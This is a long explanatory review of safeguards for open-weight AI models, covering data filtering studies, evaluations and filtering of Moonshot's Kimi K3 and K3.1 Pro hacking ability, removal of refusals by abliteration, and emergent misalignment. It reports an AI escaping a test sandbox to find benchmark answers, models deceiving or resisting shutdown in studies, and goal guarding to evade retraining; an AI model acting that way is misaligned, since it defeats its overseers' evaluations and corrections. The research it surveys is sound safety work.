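In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues used the published *Deep Ignorance* models to argue that filtering might not explain their resistance. They rescaled the strongly filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn slower, without changing either model's answers. They then fine-tuned both, along with the original versions, on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions and kept the other 100 for testing. Each run went through the questions once, in 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs.

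| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

On the training questions, a rescaling that needed no extra data or training removed the filtered model's disadvantage. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model, which had seen all the hazardous text, learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues write in their introduction that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but they later limit this conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

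The evidence fits the narrower conclusion better, partly because the comparison is uneven. The researchers rescaled the filtered model so that it learned faster, but not the unfiltered one, even though they argue that a fair test must assume the attacker picks the fastest version. The unfiltered model might also learn faster after rescaling, and then the gap could return.

The result is also less clear on the new questions than on the training questions. Rescaling cut the filtered model's disadvantage on the new questions from about 15 points to 6. Because there are only 100 new questions, the remaining gap is just six questions, too few to show whether a real difference remains.

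The attack was also very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps and tested on questions that were harder to guess. Rosati and colleagues trained on the test's own questions, including some that other models could answer without reading the question. A model could get much better at this test without learning much biology. After training, the original filtered model got 45.3% of the new questions right, about what it would have got by always choosing the longest answer.

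Finally, Rosati and colleagues used only plain gradient descent. Many people fine-tune with methods that adjust the step size for each weight separately, and these might partly cancel the effect of rescaling. They acknowledge that other methods need their own analysis.

The experiment shows that a recovery time measured on the released weights can depend on how the developer scaled them. Future tests of filtering should let the attacker rescale the model first. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly, and nobody seems to have repeated their 10,000-step attack on a rescaled model.

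### Why missing information is not a guarantee

Rosati and colleagues' theoretical argument about missing information does not depend on this experiment. If a developer removes a set of harmful documents before training and nothing else depends on them, the mutual information between the documents and the finished weights (how much you can learn about one from the other) is zero.

A model that contains no information about particular documents can still contain knowledge of their subject. A student who has never seen this year's exam may have learned most of the answers from a textbook, and a filtered model may likewise have learned enough ordinary biology to pick up the hazardous part quickly.

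A stricter requirement is that the model's output reveals nothing about the correct answers. Rosati and colleagues show that even this is not enough, with a model that has one adjustable weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is the same as x, and the model's output is a·x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it always outputs zero. Its error is

½(a − 1)²

At a = 0, the slope of this error is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore changes a from 0 to 1, after which the model is right every time. No harmful data went into the released weight, so both kinds of information were zero, yet the model recovered in one step. A guarantee based only on missing information would have to cover this case, so the number of steps it guarantees could never exceed one.

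Conversely, a model can retain all the harmful information and still be slightly slower to recover it. Suppose a model learns a harmful example first and then trains on many safe ones. Each safe example shrinks the trace of the harmful one, but the trace never vanishes, so someone who inspects the weight can still work out the harmful answer exactly. The longer the safe training goes on, the further the model is from that answer when an attacker starts retraining it. Experiments with a small language model also tended to show faster recovery when the target material came later in training.

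Rosati and colleagues describe this as a limit on guarantees and accept that filtering may still be useful. Their one-weight model is also an easy case, because the necessary feature is already present and only has to be switched on. A filtered language model may lack thousands of separate facts, which a single step can't all teach it. Experiments are needed to measure how much knowledge of dangerous biology a model can quickly build from ordinary biology.

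### Other filtering studies

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers usually publish these models openly and have preferred filtering the training data as a safeguard. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with viral proteins removed. The strictest version of the filter also removed close relatives of those proteins.

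Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. One test measured how closely the models' predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance, and cost less than $80 for the largest model.

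The cost of recovery also rose with model size and could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Data was not an obstacle in this case, because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering last longer by training against the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. During pretraining, they interrupted normal training every 50 steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

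normal: θ → θ − η∇L_kept(θ)

suppression: θ → θ + cη∇L_removed(θ)

θ is the weights, η is the step size, each L is the error on the text named, and c is the strength of the suppression. The term with the plus sign moves the weights in the direction that raises the error.

They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model with about one billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with suppression, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model the difference was only threefold, so the advantage of suppression grew with model size. General ability changed little, though the suppressed model lost some of its knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

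Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model, and far below the 305 million in the attack on *Deep Ignorance*, but the two figures measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary while learning few of the facts. In a longer attack on the two largest models, the suppressed models stayed worse at answering medical questions than the models with filtering alone, even after catching up at predicting medical text.

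Two other studies tried to make the removal more precise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a known part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. Restoring the knowledge took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as after strict filtering, but at most 50 when it had been removed by unlearning after training. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish only the reduced one.

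In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filter individual tokens, because a document worth keeping often contains a few unwanted words. Glarou and Jaggi tested this method on their largest model and found that undoing it took about twice as much retraining as undoing the removal of whole documents, but much less than undoing their own method.

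None of the models in these studies had more than seven billion parameters, and most were far smaller. If filtering keeps getting harder to undo as models grow, it could be more useful for the largest open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer, Moonshot, removed hacking material from the training data.

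## Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: a frontier open release with hacking data removed

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that improved on Kimi K3. Moonshot filtered the model's training data and reported how well it could hack with and without the filter. Two government institutes had tested K3 in July, just before Moonshot published K3's weights.

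### Testing K3 before its weights came out

Moonshot first offered K3 through its apps and paid service on 16 July 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July, so for up to eleven days outsiders could use the model but not download it. During that time, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability. They published the results on 23 July in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

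ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack the software. The test records how far the model gets, from crashing the engine to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. In the table, the US average on ExploitBench comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

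| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (strongest open model in June) | Strongest US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest US models averaged 20. But it completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. From K3's one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route through it.

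The institutes switched off the US models' safeguards to see what the models could do. K3 attempted the same work even with its safeguards in place. An attacker who wanted help with hacking therefore had little reason to fine-tune K3 or edit its weights, because it had no effective refusal to remove. Methods such as TAR and SEAM could have helped only if Moonshot had first given the model an effective safeguard.

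The assessment was quick. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

K3 was much closer to the US models in general ability than in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable, as Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so the answers would contain little on the subject, and K3 could have learned general coding from them without learning to write exploits. This explanation is a conjecture and depends on the allegation being true. If it is right, Anthropic's classifiers had unintentionally kept hacking data out of K3's training set before Moonshot removed any itself.

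### Tests on the published K3

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that Moonshot had published the weights with a technical report. The security company Irregular then ran K3 on its own machines. Its report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes three sets of tests of increasing difficulty. K3 did well on the first set, which consists of self-contained technical problems. The second set, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry an attack through several stages and systems. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of these scenarios in Irregular's tests. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began solving scenarios only in early 2026. On the third set, which requires new research on real targets, K3 made progress but solved nothing.

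Irregular also compared K3 with the strongest closed models and concluded that it trailed them mainly in reliability and less in basic security knowledge. The closed models were better at keeping a long operation on course, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a working result. A model could improve at those things without being trained on security, which helps explain what happened with K3.1 Pro.

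UK AISI said in July that it also planned to test K3 on a wider range of tasks once the weights were public. In August, K3 escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain it during a test, to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more post-training (training after pretraining). Moonshot relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The tasks came from hundreds of fields and included long coding projects.

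As this training grew, the model also became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks among those used for reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

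Moonshot measured the effect on its own unpublished test. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It solves a task if it achieves arbitrary code execution within three attempts. The table gives Moonshot's scores, including one for a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and converts each into odds (the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved).

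| Model | Tasks solved | Odds of solving a task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 0.5 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the filter | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 6.0 |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points without the filter and by 47.7 with it, so the released model kept 83% of the gain.

Percentages slightly understate the filter's effect, because scores bunch together as they approach 100%. The filter doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and cut its odds of success by more than half. UK AISI and CAISI measure hacking ability on a scale based on odds, where 400 points stand for a tenfold increase. On a similar scale, the unfiltered training added about 510 points, and the filter reduced that gain by about 140. By either measure, the released model is still far better at writing exploits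 than K3.

These scores can't be compared with the ones from ExploitBench. K3 scored about a third on both tests, even though Moonshot's test gives credit only for arbitrary code execution, which K3 never achieved on ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks therefore seem easier, or give the model more help. So K3.1 Pro's 81% doesn't show that it has overtaken the US models that averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench in July.

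### Why the filter removed so little

The most likely explanation is that writing an exploit is mostly programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how a fault behaves, write a program, run it, see why it failed and try again. Moonshot kept the training that teaches these skills because most customers want them in a coding model. Moonshot's test also gives the model the source code and a hint, so it has less to discover.

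Other tests of K3.1 Pro fit this explanation. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares its results with K3's on tests run by Artificial Analysis. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical computer tasks done by typing commands, the score rose from 13% to 67%. It rose only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 59% to 61% on a test of scientific coding. K3.1 Pro had improved most at long tasks that involve using tools and correcting mistakes. When Irregular compared K3 with the closed models, it found K3 weakest in this same area, so general training may have supplied most of the hacking ability that K3 lacked.

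The filter also applied only to the training that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro, so it could not erase what K3 had already learned about security. That knowledge can't explain the improvement by itself, since K3 had it too and solved only a third of the tasks. But the general coding practice may have built on it, and a model that had never seen any security material might have gained much less.

Another possible explanation for the 81% is that the filter missed a lot of hacking data. Security is hard to separate from ordinary software work, where programmers fix memory errors and check untrusted input every day. Moonshot's launch post gives little detail about the training data, so it's hard to judge how thorough the removal was. Telling these explanations apart would require training a large coding model from scratch on carefully filtered data, which few organisations could afford.

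### The contrast with biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering cut a model's score on one test of biothreat knowledge to the level of guessing. Moonshot's filter lowered its model's score on exploits by only about a tenth.

The biology and hacking filters targeted different kinds of knowledge. The biology filter withheld specialised facts that a model can't discover by experiment, because it has no laboratory. Hacking also requires specialised knowledge, but a model can find much of what it needs in the code it is examining and test its ideas by running them. Because a computer can immediately check whether an exploit works, a model can learn hacking through the same kind of trial and error that makes reinforcement learning effective for coding.

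This comparison is limited because the *Deep Ignorance* models were about 1/400 the size of K3.1 Pro and were trained on filtered data from the start. A much larger model might work out more of the dangerous biology from harmless textbooks. The tests also differed. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about biology, which is much easier than carrying out a biological project, while Moonshot's test required a working exploit.

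Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to withhold hacking skill the same way. Developers can usually remove material on dangerous viruses without disappointing many customers. But to remove most of a model's hacking ability, they might have to make it worse at programming, one of the main reasons people use these models.

### Whether fine-tuning would restore the rest

At launch, Moonshot did not say whether fine-tuning could recover the 9.5 points that the filter removed. Its test compared two finished models and did not simulate an attacker retraining the released one, so it measured how much the filter reduced ability at release, but not how long the reduction would last.

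An attacker would probably find training material more easily for hacking than for biology. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of old flaws, and a computer can check whether an exploit works, so the attacker would not need experts to grade every answer. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Even at one byte per parameter, the full model would take up 2,800 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold.

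An attacker might also skip retraining and let the model attempt a task many more than three times. If the filter mainly made success less frequent, extra attempts would make up for some of the loss. They would not help with tasks that the filtered model could never solve, and the published scores don't show how many of those there are.

### Outside tests of K3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro at launch, when it was available only through Moonshot's service. Franzen reports that it scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, a security test, compared with 58% for K3. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, it rose from 41% to 64%, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at 57%. Artificial Analysis (2026) presents that index as a measure of defence because it combines three tests of how well models find and fix flaws. Attackers also have to find flaws before exploiting them, so a developer cannot easily give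 defenders this ability without also giving it to attackers.

In early November, Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Moonshot AI's official download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a licence written for the model.

Later that month, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reported less impressive results. BB Arena, which also offers security exercises for training AI, tested each model on 100 private web targets it had built, without source code or hints. It counted a target as solved only if the model proved all four stages of an attack. K3.1 Pro solved 12 targets. Claude Opus 5 came first with 22, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 21.

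DeepSeek's model therefore beat K3.1 Pro on both tests, by a wider margin on BB Arena's than on Moonshot's. BB Arena's test can't show how much of that margin came from the filter, because BB Arena had no unfiltered K3.1 Pro to compare with and its results don't include K3. The tasks also differ. BB Arena's test requires a model to break into a website without seeing its code, while Moonshot's gives it the code and a hint for exploiting a known flaw. K3.1 Pro made only limited progress on BB Arena's harder, less guided targets, which no one would expect from its score of 81% on Moonshot's test.

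K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of BB Arena's 100 tasks. BB Arena excluded 11 other set-ups from its ranking because safety refusals had stopped each of them on more than ten targets. Some of those might have scored higher than the leaders if they had not refused.

### Moonshot's rule for publishing weights

Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company did not claim to have made the model harmless.

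Moonshot plans to raise the limit on hacking ability in its open releases as closed models improve. Maier reports that the company wants this ability to spread gradually. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as a team checking old software that nobody has reviewed for years. A delay gives software makers time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar ability from an open one. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly they fix those flaws and their customers install the updates.

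The usual delay may be longer than Moonshot's three months. Shortly before K3.1 Pro came out, Barry compared open and closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap, but Moonshot's comparison with closed models relies on its private test, so outsiders can't check whether the company followed its rule.

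Under the rule, a skill also counts as already available once a closed model has it. But closed models have infrastructure controls, so an open model that is slightly less capable but never refuses could be much more useful to attackers. A release can therefore add risk even if the model is well behind the frontier.

The marginal risk of releasing K3.1 Pro depends more on what other open models could already do. According to Moonshot's figures, the unfiltered version would have been better than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at writing exploits, but the released version is slightly worse. An attacker who believed those figures would have little reason to switch to K3.1 Pro unless fine-tuning could cheaply restore the lost ability.

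## Altered copies of released models, and whether a model could guard its own values

By 11 November 2026, days after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, a Hugging Face account was advertising an "unrestricted" version. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported this in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article about altered copies of open models for the news site Transformer. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

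### How altered copies spread

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces the trade in altered models from January 2024 to March 2026. Producers strip the refusals from a released model by abliteration or malicious fine-tuning. Redistributors then compress the result so that it runs on a home computer, and repost it from their own accounts. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies. Of the producers, 61% had published only one model. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts having posted 52% of the copies.

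Takedowns are much less effective because copies of a removed original stay up under other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites. One of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but the models it had spread remained available elsewhere. Action against a few redistributors would still affect more of the supply than action against producers, but anyone could then download the developer's own release and alter it again.

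Counts of these models depend heavily on the definition. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face by tracing the models and datasets each one came from. Their total includes models that never had safeguards, such as the most popular one, which had more than 19 million downloads. A third of the 11,598 had spread to five other platforms. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its search results and did not check them by hand, so its figures are approximate too.

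It is harder to find out what people do with altered models on their own computers. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or hacking. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack, and that security experts described uses in cybersecurity research and police training exercises. People can also use altered models without running them on their own hardware. In September 2026, a company began selling access for $20 a month, according to Mills's *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (2026).

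### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face bans content designed to damage or break into systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to an archived copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas also lists a clause, apparently for Australian users, that requires uploaders to minimise the risk of people using a model to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material.

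The rule against hacking tools depends partly on what a model is for. A model without refusals may write malicious code on request even if its producer did not intend it to. In early October, Hugging Face removed a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. The company left up other models with similar descriptions and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Lin and colleagues had found in 2025 that the platform did not screen for uncensored models and acted only when users reported them.

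Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that distributing the altered models freely creates obvious risks. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but public copies make models without safeguards available to everyone else. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals replied that the tool only turns a model into an "answering machine".

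Researchers are also divided. Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Arditi wants research into a way to let people customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of altered models outweigh their risks.

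### A pilot test with terrorism-related requests

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests whether models will help with terrorism. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were altered copies that other people had put online. The testers made each request once, without following up or trying to trick the model. They worded the requests in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as research.

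Across all the models, 57% of answers were outright refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Removing refusals evidently makes a large difference, but the unaltered models' refusals were already unreliable. When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond an ordinary web search.

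Two altered models are too few to represent thousands of others, and the test covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified. It also measured only how models respond to harmful requests, so it can't show whether removing refusals changes a model in other ways.

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes in a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. He had original and abliterated versions of two open models predict whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in the coming week, and collected 21,600 predictions. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 and 7.4 points for Alibaba's Qwen3. Abliteration raised Qwen3's stated confidence and very slightly lowered Gemma 4's. None of the versions had any real skill at picking stocks, so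 the differences reflect inclination rather than knowledge. The study covers one task and models abliterated by one producer, but it suggests that removing refusals also changes dispositions that people were not trying to change.

### Whoever can write the weights can write the values

There is a strong argument for accepting that a published model can't protect its own values. Those values are patterns in its weights, so anyone who can change the weights can change the values.

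Betley and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code, and the model then suggested violence and argued for eradicating humanity in answer to questions unrelated to programming, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, seems to depend on what the training data implies about the model's intentions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the data presented the same code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared.

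Domingues and colleagues tested how much the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and compared the results with the original models on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed. If r is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, the score is

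Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

This gives the increase as a share of the largest possible increase. A model that deceived in 60% of cases before and 80% afterwards would score 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets for four of the models.

| Model (parameters) | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (14 billion) | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
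| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

Model size did not explain the differences. Ministral 3 also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8 appeared able to guard its values because they trained it with LoRA adapters, which left part of its unusual architecture untouched. Someone with the weights could train that part too. The researchers also ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so a second run might give different scores.

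Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is robust. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. This dependence makes accidental misalignment harder to predict and offers little protection against an attacker, who can try many datasets.

An attacker may be able to misalign a model without training it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that carries broad misalignment and is present before fine-tuning. When the researchers added this pattern to a model that had not received the harmful training, its rate of misalignment rose as high as 45.4%. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate from 27.7% to zero, but this defense works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it.

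### Values learned in pretraining

Developers might be able to make good values survive ordinary fine-tuning by teaching them during pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Ji and colleagues (2025) found that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviours learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviours learned in pretraining last much longer. Models can even drift back towards their pretrained tendencies when trained further.

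In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They generated millions of documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems face a tempting harmful option and choose a better one. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. They then tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developer.

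The model trained only on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on the new documents. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. A difference remained after Tice and colleagues gave both models the same instruction and safety training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The first model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the second.

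These results are encouraging, but the researchers who trained the models weren't trying to reverse the new values. Although the values also survived a harmless form of further training, the method did not prevent emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Training a model directly on the opposite values would presumably be a stronger attack. The tests were also simple, because a model of this size can't carry out the long tasks in which a more capable one might misbehave.

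Tice and colleagues also found that developers could add the documents late. One version was trained on them only in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them from these documents. After safety training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version trained on them throughout. Before safety training, models trained late on documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action more often.

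An attacker could therefore use the same kind of training to undo the developer's work. A full run took about 20,000 processor-hours for 550 billion tokens. At that rate, one billion tokens would take roughly 36 processor-hours, though the attacker would also need the documents.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) calls a value "pre-train locked" if lighter methods fail to shift it by a set amount. The remedy it proposes is more pretraining, on texts chosen for the desired value. The calculation is the same as in ordinary pretraining, with a loss of

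L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(x)]

Here π_θ(x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a text x, and E is the average over the chosen texts. The formula doesn't depend on whether the new value is better or worse than the old one. If pretrained values do last longer, changing a model takes more effort, and that effort may grow with model size, but someone willing to make the effort can still change the model.

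### Training does not need the model's agreement

In ordinary fine-tuning, the trainer supplies both the questions and the desired answers, and a program changes the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The model doesn't have to be persuaded or write any answers itself, so the training would go ahead even if the model had rejected the new values in every earlier conversation.

Reinforcement learning is different because it rewards behaviour that the model itself produces. A model that recognised the training might give the answers its trainer wanted in order to preserve its underlying preferences. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research on this behaviour, which they call goal guarding. In principle, a model could resist an attacker this way. But an attacker with the weights can edit them directly or use supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't rely on the model's behaviour.

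Goal guarding would also be a dangerous ability to give a model on purpose, because an ability that might protect good values from a stranger could also prevent the developer from correcting mistaken ones.

### The model cannot check who is training it

A model would also need to distinguish an attacker from its developer. It learns about its situation from the text and other data it receives, and whoever runs the model controls that data. An attacker can claim to be the developer, invent a date or say nothing about the purpose of the training.

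A developer could try to solve this by cryptographically signing its instructions and training the model to accept only signed ones. Untampered software could then verify that an instruction came from the developer. But the attacker controls the software that checks signatures and can feed the model a false result. The attacker can also train the model to accept unsigned instructions.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 nevertheless covers cases in which Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation. Under it, Claude should then withdraw its help and become passive, but it should still not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

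This instruction could hinder a careless thief who ran Claude unchanged and let it discover the theft. A more careful thief would hide the evidence or retrain the model first. Claude follows the instruction because training put that disposition into its weights, and further training can remove it. Because withdrawing help is a form of refusal, abliteration might also weaken it. The constitution also tells Claude not to resist retraining, including retraining that would remove this instruction.

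The rule makes even less sense for an open model, because it is normal for strangers to have the weights on their computers. Claude's weights are supposed to stay with Anthropic and its partners, so finding them on a stranger's computer would be a sign of theft.

### Who counts as unauthorised

Open licences usually let people modify a model, so the developer has already authorised most of the people who retrain it. Inside a company, "unauthorised" can mean that someone skipped the approval process, but there is no such process after an open release.

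Licences can still forbid particular uses. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind the web applications they studied were being used in ways that broke their licences. But whether someone breaches a licence often depends on what they do with a model after changing it. A fraudster and a security researcher could make the same change to the same weights, and only the fraudster might be breaking the licence.

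A developer could avoid this problem by protecting against only a few tasks that it would not authorise for any member of the public, such as help with biological weapons. It would then have to recognise the task but not the person. This seems reasonable for a narrow body of dangerous knowledge, where data filtering has had some success.

Tamper-resistant training is harder to apply to values. If it had effectively stopped people from training models to deceive, for example, it would have prevented research by Domingues and colleagues, who deliberately made models more deceptive to study how fine-tuning goes wrong. Fafuła's results also suggest that values are not neatly separate, since removing refusals changed how models judged stocks.

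### Locks would preserve mistakes

Locking a model's values would preserve the bad ones as well as the good. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but if GPT-4o had been an open model with locked values, its users could not have corrected it themselves.

Repairing a model's values is difficult even without tamper resistance. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which common remedies for emergent misalignment hid it instead of removing it. The repaired models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Earlier studies had reported that a little good training could quickly reverse the misalignment. Rao and colleagues found that most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers in the training data.

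People may also have good reasons to want values that the developer did not choose. *Alignment midtraining for animals* is an attempt to add values by training a model further on documents written for that purpose. A safeguard that treated every change in values as an attack would block such work.

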